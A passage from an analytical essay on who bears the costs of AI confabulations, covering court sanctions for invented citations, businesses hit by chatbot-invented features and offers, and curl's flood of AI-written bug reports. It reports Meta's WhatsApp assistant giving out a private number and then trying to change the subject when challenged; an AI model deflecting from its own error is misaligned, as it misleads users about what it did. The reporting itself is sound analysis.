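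There is better evidence that opponents and courts have more to read. According to Shah and Levy, people without lawyers (pro se litigants) filed about 11 per cent of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of documents and orders in the first 180 days of a pro se case rose from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total per court rose 158 per cent. Cohen-Sasson found that freely written complaints with signs of AI drafting had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 for the rest. In a 5,000-word complaint, that is about eight more citations for the other side to look up. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written by someone who worked at a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, describes more and longer filings that looked increasingly professional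 but were still legally unsound.

Not all of this extra work is a cost of confabulation. Some of it comes from people with a real grievance who could not have sued before, and a defendant who has wronged someone should have to answer for it. Nan Zhong, who is suing several universities for rejecting his son, told Law360 Pulse that he couldn't find a lawyer to take the case and that AI had been "a game changer" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). But Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says in the same article that nobody has shown that AI caused people to sue who otherwise wouldn't have. Consumer debt was also rising, and pro se filings rose around the Great Recession too. Cases handled by lawyers have also become busier, with 22.5 entries in the first 180 days, up from 18.2.

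The results so far don't suggest that AI has uncovered many strong claims. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study and 53.6 per cent of the others. Shah and Levy found that pro se litigants win fewer than 1 per cent of their cases, about the same share as before.

### The rules that move the cost

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. An opponent who exposes an invented precedent and wins the case still has to pay its own legal fees unless an exception applies, and federal judges use three such exceptions.

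Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court paper, lawyer or not, to certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and that their claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel told the lawyers that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". A judge can penalize a violation, but only as much as is needed to deter people from repeating it.

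Rule 11 is a poor way to repay an opponent for finding invented precedents. A party who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper. If the filer withdraws it, the request can't go ahead and the opponent gets nothing under the rule. When the judge raises the matter without a request, any money under Rule 11 goes to the court. The court can order payment of the opponent's legal fees under the rule only if the opponent's request succeeds.

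Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court's process. Generally after finding bad faith, they can make the offender pay the other side's fees, but only those the misconduct caused. Judge Katherine Polk Failla used this power together with Rule 11 in February 2026 against a lawyer who kept filing invented citations after she had warned him, according to the National Law Review. The third tool, a statute (28 U.S.C. § 1927), lets judges make a lawyer who drags out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously" personally pay the resulting costs and fees. Most courts don't apply it to people who represent themselves, who are the largest group in the database.

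In England, the loser normally pays much of the winner's costs. A judge can also make a wasted costs order against a lawyer whose conduct was improper, unreasonable or negligent, even without bad faith. In *Ayinde v Haringey* in 2025, a barrister and a law centre each had to pay £2,000 to the local council their client was suing, after they cited cases that didn't exist and dismissed the council's requests for copies.

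### Fines and fee awards in practice

A fine punishes the filer and normally goes to the government, while a fee award compensates the opponent for some of the work the filer caused. News reports often add the two and call the total a sanction, which hides how much the opponent received. These five orders show how much the split can vary.

| Order | Fine | Paid to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 | Nothing |
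| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, 2025 | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Order against an Illinois law firm, 2025 | None reported | $59,500 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025 and 2026 | $15,500 | About $94,700 |
| Order in Riverhead, New York, 2026 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Avianca didn't ask for its legal fees, so it bore the cost of exposing the well-known fake citations filed against it. Other opposing parties have since begun asking for theirs. Bloomberg Law reports that the largest sums now come from requests to be paid for time spent fighting filings tainted by AI. In the Illinois case, the money went to the law firm that discovered the fake citations.

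The Oregon case is the largest US order involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count, at $110,204.38. In December 2025 the court fined the lawyer, struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed the client's claims. The lawyer had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases were meant to support, which the court called a cover-up. The rest of the total appears to come from a second order in March 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a slightly lower total of $109,700 as "combined sanctions and adverse costs". If the total includes the fine, the opponents' costs were about six times the fine, and they would have borne nearly all of the loss if the court had stopped at the fine.

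The Riverhead order separated sanctions from reimbursement. Two lawyers each had to pay a $1,000 sanction, and their firm had to pay the other side's lawyers $8,000 for the fees and costs of responding, according to *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (Mealey's, 2026).

UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* notes that the opposing lawyers in *Noland* had not warned the court about the invented citations and learned of them only from its order to show cause. The appeal court gave this as its reason for refusing to make the offending lawyer pay them anything. That is fair to the opposing lawyers, who had no search to charge for, but the court had done the search itself and was not paid by the hour for it.

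The ruling encourages opponents to check citations, and other judges have asked them to. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, also on UIC Law Library's list, the court called for "greater diligence in flagging citation errors". But fee awards cover only the searches that find something, so an opponent who checks thirty citations and finds them all real bears the cost. Opponents now have more reason to do this routine checking, and its total cost may well exceed the awards.

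No order in this group reimburses the court for its own time. Fines don't do so directly, because judges set them to deter rather than to cover staff hours, and the money doesn't usually return to the court that did the work. Some of it never reaches the public treasury. In New York, a sanction on a lawyer goes to a fund for clients whose lawyers have stolen from them. A federal judge in Philadelphia ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal services provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

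### How often anyone pays

Most filers pay nothing, though large orders make the news. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 (27 per cent) of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer. The median, counting both fines and fee awards, was $3,000.

The share is lower once we include people without lawyers. Charlotin's list showed 50 decisions from several countries for 9 to 23 January 2026. Only five ordered a payment, and only two of those payments were clearly for the opponent's costs. Another 21 decisions were warnings. Four were orders to show cause, so a few more payments may have followed. In one Israeli case, the party that cited an invented precedent won but lost its right to recover costs, which helped the opponent without any payment.

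Judges may have good reasons to issue only a warning. The invention may not have affected the case, or the filer may have admitted it at once, and courts have cited such reasons in their orders. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and added that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Leniency for honesty makes economic sense because an early admission spares everyone further searching and arguing. But even a sensible warning leaves the opponent with the cost of the search.

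Many filers couldn't pay a large award. Among Cohen-Sasson's freely written complaints with signs of AI drafting, 27.3 per cent came from people with a fee waiver, which means they had declared that they couldn't afford the $405 filing fee. An order to pay thousands to the other side would be worth little against them. Courts do sometimes make such orders against pro se litigants. Charlotin's database records that a California appeal court ordered one to pay $64,235 in fines and costs in December 2025. More often, courts use other measures. According to other entries in the database, an Alberta court ignored the false citations and imposed no costs, while a Florida court dismissed a man's appeals and barred him from filing more in related matters without a lawyer's signature. The Florida order may prevent further false citations, but it doesn't reimburse the other side for time already spent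 searching for the invented cases.

Lawyers are better able to pay, though few of those involved work at large firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention, but a solo lawyer ruined by a fine would have little left to compensate the opposing party.

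A client can lose a case because of the lawyer's mistake. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reported that Failla's February 2026 order awarded the opponents their fees and entered default judgment against Affable Avenue, the company the lawyer was defending in a trademark case. The company therefore lost without a decision on the merits. It could try to sue its lawyer, but that would mean the expense of another lawsuit.

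The developer of the AI model pays nothing under any of these rules. They apply to the people who sign court papers or conduct the case, and OpenAI does neither when a lawyer pastes an answer from ChatGPT into a brief. Courts rarely establish whose product was responsible. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer. Sanctions will affect a developer only if they lead lawyers to choose more reliable tools, and a pro se litigant who uses a free chatbot once has little reason to compare tools. Nippon Life, an insurer, has instead sued OpenAI itself.

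The supplier doesn't bear the cost even when a court excuses the user. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in California in January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a criminal case that didn't exist. The court accepted that the mistake came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. It may have been right not to punish someone for trusting a reputable source, but the decision left the other side to pay for both searching for the case and the failed request for sanctions.

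## Businesses, support staff and software maintainers: invented products, features and faults

A judge can make a lawyer pay for citing an invented precedent, because the lawyer signed the brief, but a restaurant has nobody to bill when customers ask for a discount that an AI model made up. The customers only believed what they read, and the AI company may never have dealt with the restaurant.

### When the chatbot is the company's own

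The position is simpler if a business runs the chatbot itself. Air Canada passenger Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount retroactively. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages and honour the invented policy, according to *ChatGPT made up a product feature out of thin air*. The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot.

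In 2025, the support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, invented a rule against using one subscription on several machines. Some customers announced that they were cancelling before an employee could explain that no such rule existed. An engineering manager at another software company told Fortune that he would be cautious about relying entirely on a bot for support, because customers could lose confidence if they knew it sometimes made errors.

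Both companies chose to use a chatbot, presumably to save on support staff, so the cost of its mistakes is part of the expense of using it. When somebody else's chatbot makes a false claim about a company, that company hasn't agreed to the risk, saves nothing on wages, and may not find out until customers start asking for something it doesn't sell.

### The feature that Soundslice didn't have

Soundslice is a website for learning and teaching music. Its scanner turns users' uploaded photographs of sheet music into notation they can edit and play back. The founder, Adrian Holovaty, watches the error logs for images the scanner handles badly. In 2025 he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations there (Holovaty 2025, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*). They contained ASCII tablature, a basic way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters,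 which Soundslice had never supported.

Holovaty was puzzled for weeks. Then he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played.

About five to ten of these images arrived each day for a month or two, according to an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*. That makes roughly 150 to 600 images, too few to cost much to store. The damage was to the company's reputation. Slashdot's *Soundslice Adds ASCII Tab Support After ChatGPT Hallucinates Feature* quotes Holovaty telling TechCrunch that new users had been "confidently told we would do something that we don't actually do".

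Holovaty saw three options. Soundslice could ignore the uploads, which would take no work but would leave new users frustrated with the product, though the company had never promised them anything. It could put up a banner saying that the feature didn't exist. That would take little work, but everyone would see the banner, including the many users who had never asked ChatGPT about Soundslice, and he thought it would be "disproportional and lame". Or it could spend a few hours building the feature.

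Soundslice built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in the scanner to tell people about it. The importer had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. He was happy to add a tool that helps people, but felt that the company's hand "was forced in a weird way", and wondered whether it should develop features in response to misinformation.

Slashdot readers argued about whether Holovaty had any reason to complain. One called the episode free marketing. Another replied that it wasn't free, because Soundslice had to either disappoint potential customers or spend money on a feature. Both could be right. Soundslice chose to build the feature rather than turn these visitors away, but it may still be worse off than if ChatGPT had never mentioned tablature. That depends on how many visitors became paying customers and what else Holovaty would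 have done with the time, and he hasn't given figures for either.

Soundslice was also lucky that the feature ChatGPT invented was easy to add. The site could already display and play music, so it needed only a new way to import the notes. If ChatGPT had told people that Soundslice would mail them a printed songbook, the company could not have provided one with a few hours of programming.

### Invented offers and stock

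Making a false claim true is harder for a restaurant, because it has to pay for the discount on every order. In August 2025 customers of Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for deals they had seen in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. One was a second pizza for $4 with a small pizza at the regular price, and another was a large pizza for the price of a small one. The owner, Eva Gannon, told the trade magazine PMQ that neither was true and that the restaurant had never offered the $4 deal. The summaries reportedly got some menu items wrong too.

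In a story carried by WSB-TV, Gannon's family told reporters about the customers' calls and comments. The restaurant said on Facebook that angry customers were yelling at its employees and that it would not honour the offers. Refusing saved it the price of the pizzas, but the staff still had to argue with customers, and some customers may not have come back.

At least one of the offers was based on a real one. Midwest Frontier AI's *Three Ways Customers Learn About Your Business from Google AI* points out that the pizzeria's own Facebook page had advertised a large pizza for the price of a small one, but only on Wednesdays. Google's summary apparently dropped the condition. This makes little difference to an employee facing an angry customer, but it affects the remedy, because the restaurant can clarify its own posts.

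Shop workers have similar arguments about stock. In a video with more than 182,000 views, an employee of the car parts chain AutoZone said she told a customer that the shop didn't carry a product, and the customer cited ChatGPT to contradict her. Commenters recalled customers who wanted invented paint colours and books, according to Motor1's *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out*. These are anecdotes, and a shop's own website can also be wrong about its stock.

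The evidence on invented discount codes is thinner still. SimplyCodes, a coupon site with an interest in the subject, warns that ChatGPT will make up plausible codes such as "SAVE20NOW" when asked for one. It also says that only 35.6 per cent of the codes on coupon aggregator sites work, so shops were already hearing from people with useless codes. No shop seems to have published how many complaints about chatbot codes its support desk receives, so it is unclear whether they are a serious nuisance or hardly noticeable among complaints about other codes.

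### The hot springs at Weldborough

False claims about a place can burden people who don't run the business in question. Kristy Probert keeps a pub in Weldborough, a remote town in north-east Tasmania. She told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in comments repeated by We Are Explorers, that many people rang or turned up looking for the Weldborough Hot Springs over a couple of months around the start of 2026. There are no hot springs there. Probert offered to buy one group beer all night if they found the springs and came back, but Euronews (2026) reports that they didn't return.

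The visitors had read an article on the Tasmania Tours website, which described the springs as a "peaceful escape" and illustrated them with AI-generated images. The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI* dates the post to July 2025. Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* (2026) reports that the operator, Australian Tours and Cruises, admitted that the AI it used to write promotional articles had "completely messed up".

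Like the freelancer behind the summer reading list, the tour company left strangers to deal with its readers. The tourists lost the most because they paid for the journey. Probert lost time on the phone but may have gained some lunch customers.

### Wrong phone numbers

In 2025 Barry Smethurst asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for the helpline of TransPennine Express, a British train company. The Guardian reported that it gave him the number of James Gray, a property executive in Oxfordshire. Smethurst noticed that the number looked private and challenged the assistant, which replied that it shouldn't have shared it and tried to change the subject.

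*Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline* reports that, according to a Meta spokesperson, Gray's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's. That may explain the mistake, but it wouldn't have spared Gray any calls. The same kind of mistake could also affect other people. A model that gets the first five digits of an eleven-digit British mobile number right and guesses the rest could produce any of a million numbers, many of which belong to somebody.

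Gray's case involved one user, who was suspicious. A chatbot that gave everyone the same wrong number would cause far more trouble. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 prompts about brands to seven AI models. The models gave a phone number 91 per cent of the time, but only 64 per cent matched the brand's customer service page. The agency counts the rest as wrong, though some may be old numbers or lines to another department, so the share that would reach a stranger is probably much lower. Its figures for individual models range from 68 per cent correct for ChatGPT to 89 per cent for Gemini. These are all above the overall 64 per cent, so the agency must have calculated them differently.

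### Invented security flaws

Gannon could tell at once that an offer was false because she knew what her pizzeria sold, but a software maintainer can't judge a reported security flaw so quickly. To check a claim that a particular function can write past the end of its allotted memory, for example, the maintainer has to read the code and try to make it happen. Ignoring the report is risky, because an attacker could exploit a real flaw.

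The best-documented case is curl, a free tool and library that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He is the only member of its seven-person security team who works on it full time.

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Bad reports were common before AI became the main complaint. In October 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) reported that 65.3 per cent of submissions weren't bugs. Some of these came from people who had run an automatic scanner and insisted that its findings deserved a reward.

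In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 per cent of that year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written material. Only about 5 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities. Reports averaged about two a week, but eight had arrived in the latest week. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, so it could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of these people might have only three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could use up all that time.

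The AI share is uncertain because the team couldn't always tell how someone had written a report. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg gave a range of 30 to 70 per cent. AI was also helping competent people find real flaws. By January 2026 he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a news report that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

The bounty made the problem worse. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of a little over $1,100 each. Suppose someone used a chatbot to write a hundred reports and one was right. The sender would earn about $11 per report for a few minutes' work on each, while the other 99 would take the maintainers between about 150 and 1,200 hours. Stenberg thought many senders believed they were helping.

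The team tried to make people check before submitting. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, but LWN reported that three or four people answered honestly before people stopped admitting to it. The team also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Stenberg also considered charging a fee for each report, refundable if the report was sound. This would have made the senders of bad reports pay for them, but he decided against it because handling international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people with real findings. Instead, curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to get rid of the bad reports, even though the scheme had brought in good ones for years.

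Most projects probably had an easier time than curl. HackerOne, the company that hosted curl's bounty, compared it with other open-source projects that pay for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports those projects received had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly, while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected the money was a large part of the explanation, but the other projects were paying too, and he said he didn't know why curl was hit so much harder.

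### Fewer inventions, more reports

The number of reports fell substantially after the bounty ended. In March, after a month of taking reports through GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne without offering rewards. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI, but slop was no longer a problem. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that about 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the flood of slop.

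The bounty ended at about the same time as models improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. Removing the money probably explains the quiet February, but not why so many good reports followed when there was nothing to earn. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Those projects can't all have just ended a bounty, so better models and tools are probably the main reason.

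The curl project had enrolled in a free service from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which scans open-source code for vulnerabilities. The first email, in November 2026, listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The service found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases but overstated how serious most of them were.

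Reports now often come with a small program that triggers the fault, so maintainers can check them more easily. But the reports are also hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and they often describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

The time lost on reports that lead nowhere may have fallen less than the disappearance of slop suggests. Earlier in 2026, about 43 per cent of vulnerability reports described an ordinary bug. If another 16 per cent were real vulnerabilities, around four in ten were neither, although some of those will have been duplicates of real findings. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, so at that rate about three a week would be neither. In the first half of 2025, it received only about two reports a week in total.

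Most of the maintainers' work now comes from true reports. By November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the entire bounty. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one flaw was serious enough to bring the October release forward. This work makes curl safer for everyone who uses it, so it should not be counted as a cost of confabulation. It still falls on a few people, many of whom are not paid for it, while the companies that rely on curl mostly contribute nothing.

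The maintainers have started to limit the time they spend on vulnerability reports. They refused all reports throughout July 2026 and found it such a relief that they expect to do it again. Since 26 October they have asked people to submit less serious reports in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

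### Getting a chatbot corrected

A business has to discover a chatbot's claim before it can correct it. Soundslice found out only because users uploaded their conversations and Holovaty looked at the logs. Staff can ask the main chatbots the questions customers are likely to ask, but the answers vary, so one correct answer doesn't prove that every customer will get the same one.

If the claim comes from a web page, someone can change the page. The tour operator deleted its article about Weldborough. Stefanina's could put the day and an end date on every post about a deal. Seer Interactive advises companies to start with their own customer service pages, which they control most directly. But 59 per cent of the sources the models cited in its test belonged to third parties such as GetHuman, a directory of company contacts. Contact numbers on such sites can be out of date or open to scammers,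 and a company can only ask the site to fix them. Better pages should help with chatbots that search the web before they answer, but it is unclear how much, because nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after test.

404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* notes that Soundslice had never advertised tablature import, so the company had no error on its own website to correct. A language model also doesn't keep an entry for each company that someone can look up and edit. OpenAI could have trained the model further, blocked that answer or had ChatGPT check Soundslice's website before describing the company, but Soundslice could do none of these things.

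Holovaty's company could have asked OpenAI to correct ChatGPT, but he doesn't mention doing so. Chatbots generally have a button for reporting bad answers, but developers don't have to act on the reports, and none seems to publish how many businesses ask for corrections or how many get them. The programmer Simon Willison thought it was easier to build the feature than to convince OpenAI to patch ChatGPT (*Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*).

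Warning customers is the easiest measure and probably the least effective. Stefanina's asked people not to use Google AI to look up its specials and to check its Facebook page or website instead. But it posted the warning on Facebook, where anyone reading could already see the real offers. Midwest Frontier AI adds that many customers don't realise they are using AI, because the summary appears at the top of an ordinary Google search. It recommends that staff explain what is wrong with the offer, for instance that it is valid only on Wednesdays, and avoid calling it fake. A customer who is told the offer is fake and then finds the Wednesday deal on the restaurant's own page will conclude that the staff were lying.

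## How much of the cost is measured

Most third parties have at best an impression of how much AI confabulations burden them. The curl maintainers keep careful figures, but nobody seems to have counted the calls Stefanina's took about pizza deals that AI had garbled. Existing counts of AI errors cover wrong answers, news stories, court decisions or disasters. They leave out the time third parties lose, such as a librarian's half hour.

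### Test scores, press reports and court records

A hallucination benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), a marketing site's collection of published scores, notes that "hallucination rate" can mean at least four things. The term may refer to how often a model strays from a document it is summarising, gets facts wrong from memory, repeats false news or cites the wrong source. Even on a single test, the rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking without web access, 3.1 per cent of its claims contained a factual error, but 10.9 per cent of its responses contained at least one. The rate per response matters more to third parties, because one false claim is enough to send someone to a library.

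Neither figure measures what users did with the wrong answers. A user may ignore a wrong answer, catch the mistake or forward the answer to an archive, and only the last burdens a third party. The test questions also differ from ordinary ones. OpenAI says its 2026 results on deliberately difficult prompts "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in normal use. If a developer halved a model's error rate while its use tripled, the number of wrong answers would still rise by half.

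The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, comes closer to measuring consequences. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But it relies largely on press reports, and it counts events rather than the harm each one caused. It includes WKAR's story about Michigan librarians, but records no hours or cost and doesn't link the story to an incident. Soundslice has an entry, Incident 1216, whose only report is Holovaty's blog post. All the stray uploads and hours of programming count as one incident, the same as a fatal crash. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news articles automatically, so it also misses anything journalists didn't cover.

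Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, used such records to study how chatbot failures harm the organisations that deploy them. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations. The main harm was reputational in almost 90 per cent of cases, which they think is partly because they relied on public reports. It was financial in only two. In the larger of these, Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in a promotional video, but that figure does not measure anyone's extra work.

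Harm to a librarian could not have appeared in that study, because the researchers counted only harm to deployers. They also needed most of the conversation to be public, and someone who receives an invented title by email usually does not see the conversation it came from.

Damien Charlotin's court database has better records, since some of its decisions include a sum of money, but it contains only the confabulations that somebody noticed. Fortune (2026) reported that cases rose from two or three a month to around five a day in about a year. More lawyers and litigants may have been citing invented cases, or more opponents may have been checking citations, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

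### What developers must report by law

Developers know more about their products than journalists do, but the thresholds for legally required incident reports exclude almost all the costs that invented books, discounts and software flaws impose on third parties.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The last category has no minimum loss, so it might cover a chatbot's false accusation against a named person, though not a fruitless search for a novel that a chatbot made up.

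California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It covers events such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely.

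If each search wastes half an hour worth $20, it would take 50 million searches to lose $1 billion. Even then, no developer would have to report the losses, because each search is a separate event and lost time is not property damage. This is reasonable for laws that aim to give early warning of disasters, and regulators would not want a separate report for every invented novel. Regular statistics would be a better way to measure small, widespread losses, but none of the three laws seems to require them.

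### The $186 survey

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, put the cost of poor AI-made work at $186 per employee per month. They call such work workslop, which BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines as AI-generated content that "looks good, but lacks substance". The research arm of BetterUp, a coaching company, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

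BetterUp reports that the researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers combined this time with respondents' self-reported salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month. They put the loss for an organisation of 10,000 workers at over $9 million a year.

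These two figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 40 per cent or so of employees who received any workslop, which would make the average over the whole workforce about $75 a month. If $186 were the average over all employees, the cost for 10,000 people would be $22.3 million a year, and the figures would not match.

AI may be responsible for only part of that cost. The accounting magazine AB quotes Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, as saying that each instance took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. By that estimate, the recipient would have spent about an hour and a half on the work anyway. If the $186 covers the full time, AI added closer to $34 for each affected employee.

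These estimates depend on what respondents remembered and what they chose to call workslop. The Decoder reports that respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the work content they received was workslop. Colleagues could easily disagree about whether a particular report was.

The survey also mostly measured workslop sent between colleagues. According to The Decoder, 40 per cent of it came from coworkers, 18 per cent went from staff to their managers and 16 per cent from managers to their staff. If these groups don't overlap, about three quarters of it stayed inside the firm. An employer whose staff send each other padded slides pays both the sender and the recipient, gains whatever time the sender saved, and can forbid the practice. The firm that allows the practice also bears the loss, so it isn't an external cost. Workslop doesn't have to contain anything false either, since a report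 can count as workslop just because it is far too long.

The $186 figure has nevertheless started to be cited as a cost to outsiders. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains an essay by the AI model Claude about fabricated answers, and the accompanying summary lists the $186 among the costs that "other people" bear.

### Where the $67.4 billion comes from

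The largest figure in circulation is $67.4 billion, supposedly what AI hallucinations cost businesses worldwide in 2024. Those who repeat it disagree about who calculated it. UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026), a guide for business owners in Hong Kong, credits an analysis by Suprmind, a product that has several AI models check one another. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits research compiled by Four Dots, the marketing agency that built Suprmind. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack.

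The $67.4 billion figure traces back to the *AI Hallucination Report 2025* from the website AllAboutAI. Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year* and Spivack's *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (2025) both take the number from that website. *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, dated 24 May 2025, seems to be the earliest dated repetition.

No one seems to have published a method for the figure. UD says it includes bad decisions, legal disputes, customer complaints, damage to reputation and time spent verifying AI output, but does not explain how anyone measured these or decided that AI had caused them. Spivack nonetheless called the losses "documented". Four Dots' headline presented a figure for one year as an annual cost, and ViviScape added a projection of $112 billion for 2025.

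The $67.4 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with another that often appears beside it. Spivack and Four Dots both cite Forrester, a market research firm, for a cost of about $14,200 per employee per year, which Four Dots describes as the cost of verifying AI output. At that rate, $67.4 billion would cover only 4.7 million employees worldwide and leave nothing for bad decisions or lawsuits. Far more people than that use AI at work, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or cover much less than people assume.

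The $67.4 billion figure is best ignored, mainly because nobody can check it. Spivack's article ends with a call for automated fact-checking and Four Dots sells a checking tool, so both also have an interest in a large number, though that alone wouldn't make it false. Even a sound estimate of this kind would mainly measure losses to businesses that chose to use AI, and almost none of the cost to third parties such as a pizzeria or a public library.

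### A formula for one organisation

It is easier to start with a single organisation and multiply:

yearly cost = requests × share written with AI × share of those containing an invention × extra hours for each × hourly wage

The table below applies the formula to an imaginary library that receives 10,000 questions a year by email. The middle column is an illustration, and the other two show how much the result changes when two of the assumptions are different.

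| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed questions a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Share written with AI | 15% | 15% | 15% | Library of Virginia's estimate for its own email |
| Share of those with an invention | 10% | One third | 60% | Assumed |
| Extra time for each | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Assumed |
| Hourly wage | $40 | $40 | $40 | Assumed |
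| **Hours a year** | **37.5** | **250** | **900** | Calculated |
| **Cost a year** | **$1,500** | **$10,000** | **$36,000** | Calculated |

The low result is about one working week, and the high one is about half of a full-time job. A library manager can't currently tell which is closer to the actual workload, although the high result might justify a new policy and the low one would hardly be worth discussing.

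The true range is probably wider at both ends. The 15 per cent is one library's estimate, and if the real share were 30 per cent, every result would double. The high case, however, combines many invented titles with long searches. These are unlikely to occur together for long, because staff who see invented titles every day should get quicker at recognising them.

The extra time depends on what the patron would have done without the chatbot. If the patron would not have made a request, all the time spent on it is extra. But someone who asks for an invented article on Virginia land law may well have emailed anyway to ask for a real one, and then the extra time is only the difference between handling the two requests.

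The formula leaves out the extra time staff may spend on emails that contain no inventions. In the middle case, 500 emails contain an invention and 9,500 don't. If staff spent one more minute (another assumed number) on each of those 9,500 because they no longer trusted references in general, that would add 158 hours to the 250 spent on the inventions themselves.

None of these sums would appear in the library's accounts either. The library pays the same salaries whether its staff look for real books or nonexistent ones, but questions wait longer or other work doesn't get done. This may be one reason so few organisations have measured the loss.

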